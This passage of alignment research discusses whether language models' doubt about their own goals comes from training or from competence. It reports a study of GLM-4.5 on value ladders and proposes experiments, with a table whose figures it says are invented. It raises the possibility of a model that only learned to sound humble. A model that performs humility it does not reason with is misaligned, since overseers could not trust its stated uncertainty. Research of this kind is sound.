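Ajayi and colleagues tested GLM-4.5 on value ladders before and after post-training, the stage that turns a system that continues text into an assistant, without reasoning in either case. The model already responded to the rungs before post-training, and post-training may mainly have turned slight leanings into firm choices. A test for an overall trend found one in 87.4% of the earlier version's curves and 79.1% of the later version's. Strict monotonicity was 10.1% before and 79.5% after, but they measured the earlier version differently, through the probabilities it gave to each answer, and small dips in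 those probabilities can make a curve fail.

Researchers would have to vary training and competence independently to separate their effects. They could build models of two sizes and, at each size, train some on material about doubting one's own values and remove such material from the training of the others. They could then give all the models long tasks whose goals turn out to be unclear, and count how often each model notices. The figures in the table are invented to show what different explanations would predict.

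| Explanation | Small, without the material | Large, without the material | Small, with the material | Large, with the material |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence alone | 10% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Training alone | 10% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Both are necessary | 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% |

Leaving out the special training isn't enough, because ordinary training text includes many people wondering what they ought to value. A large model might express doubt because it imitates these people better than a small model does. Researchers would also have to remove much of that text, which would be difficult and might weaken the model in other ways.

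Measuring what models do about their uncertainty, instead of how often they mention it, would also help. Researchers could offer a model two sources of information about its goal, one reliable and one too weak to change its choice, like the source that was worth nothing to the 60/40 agent. A model that had only learned to sound humble would probably consult both, while one that reasoned about its uncertainty would judge only the first worth consulting. If larger models told the two sources apart better without any training on such cases, that would be evidence of competence.

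Researchers could also train models to say they are certain of their goals, then give them a goal with an obvious gap. If the larger models still asked about the gap, their competence would partly explain why they did so despite the training.
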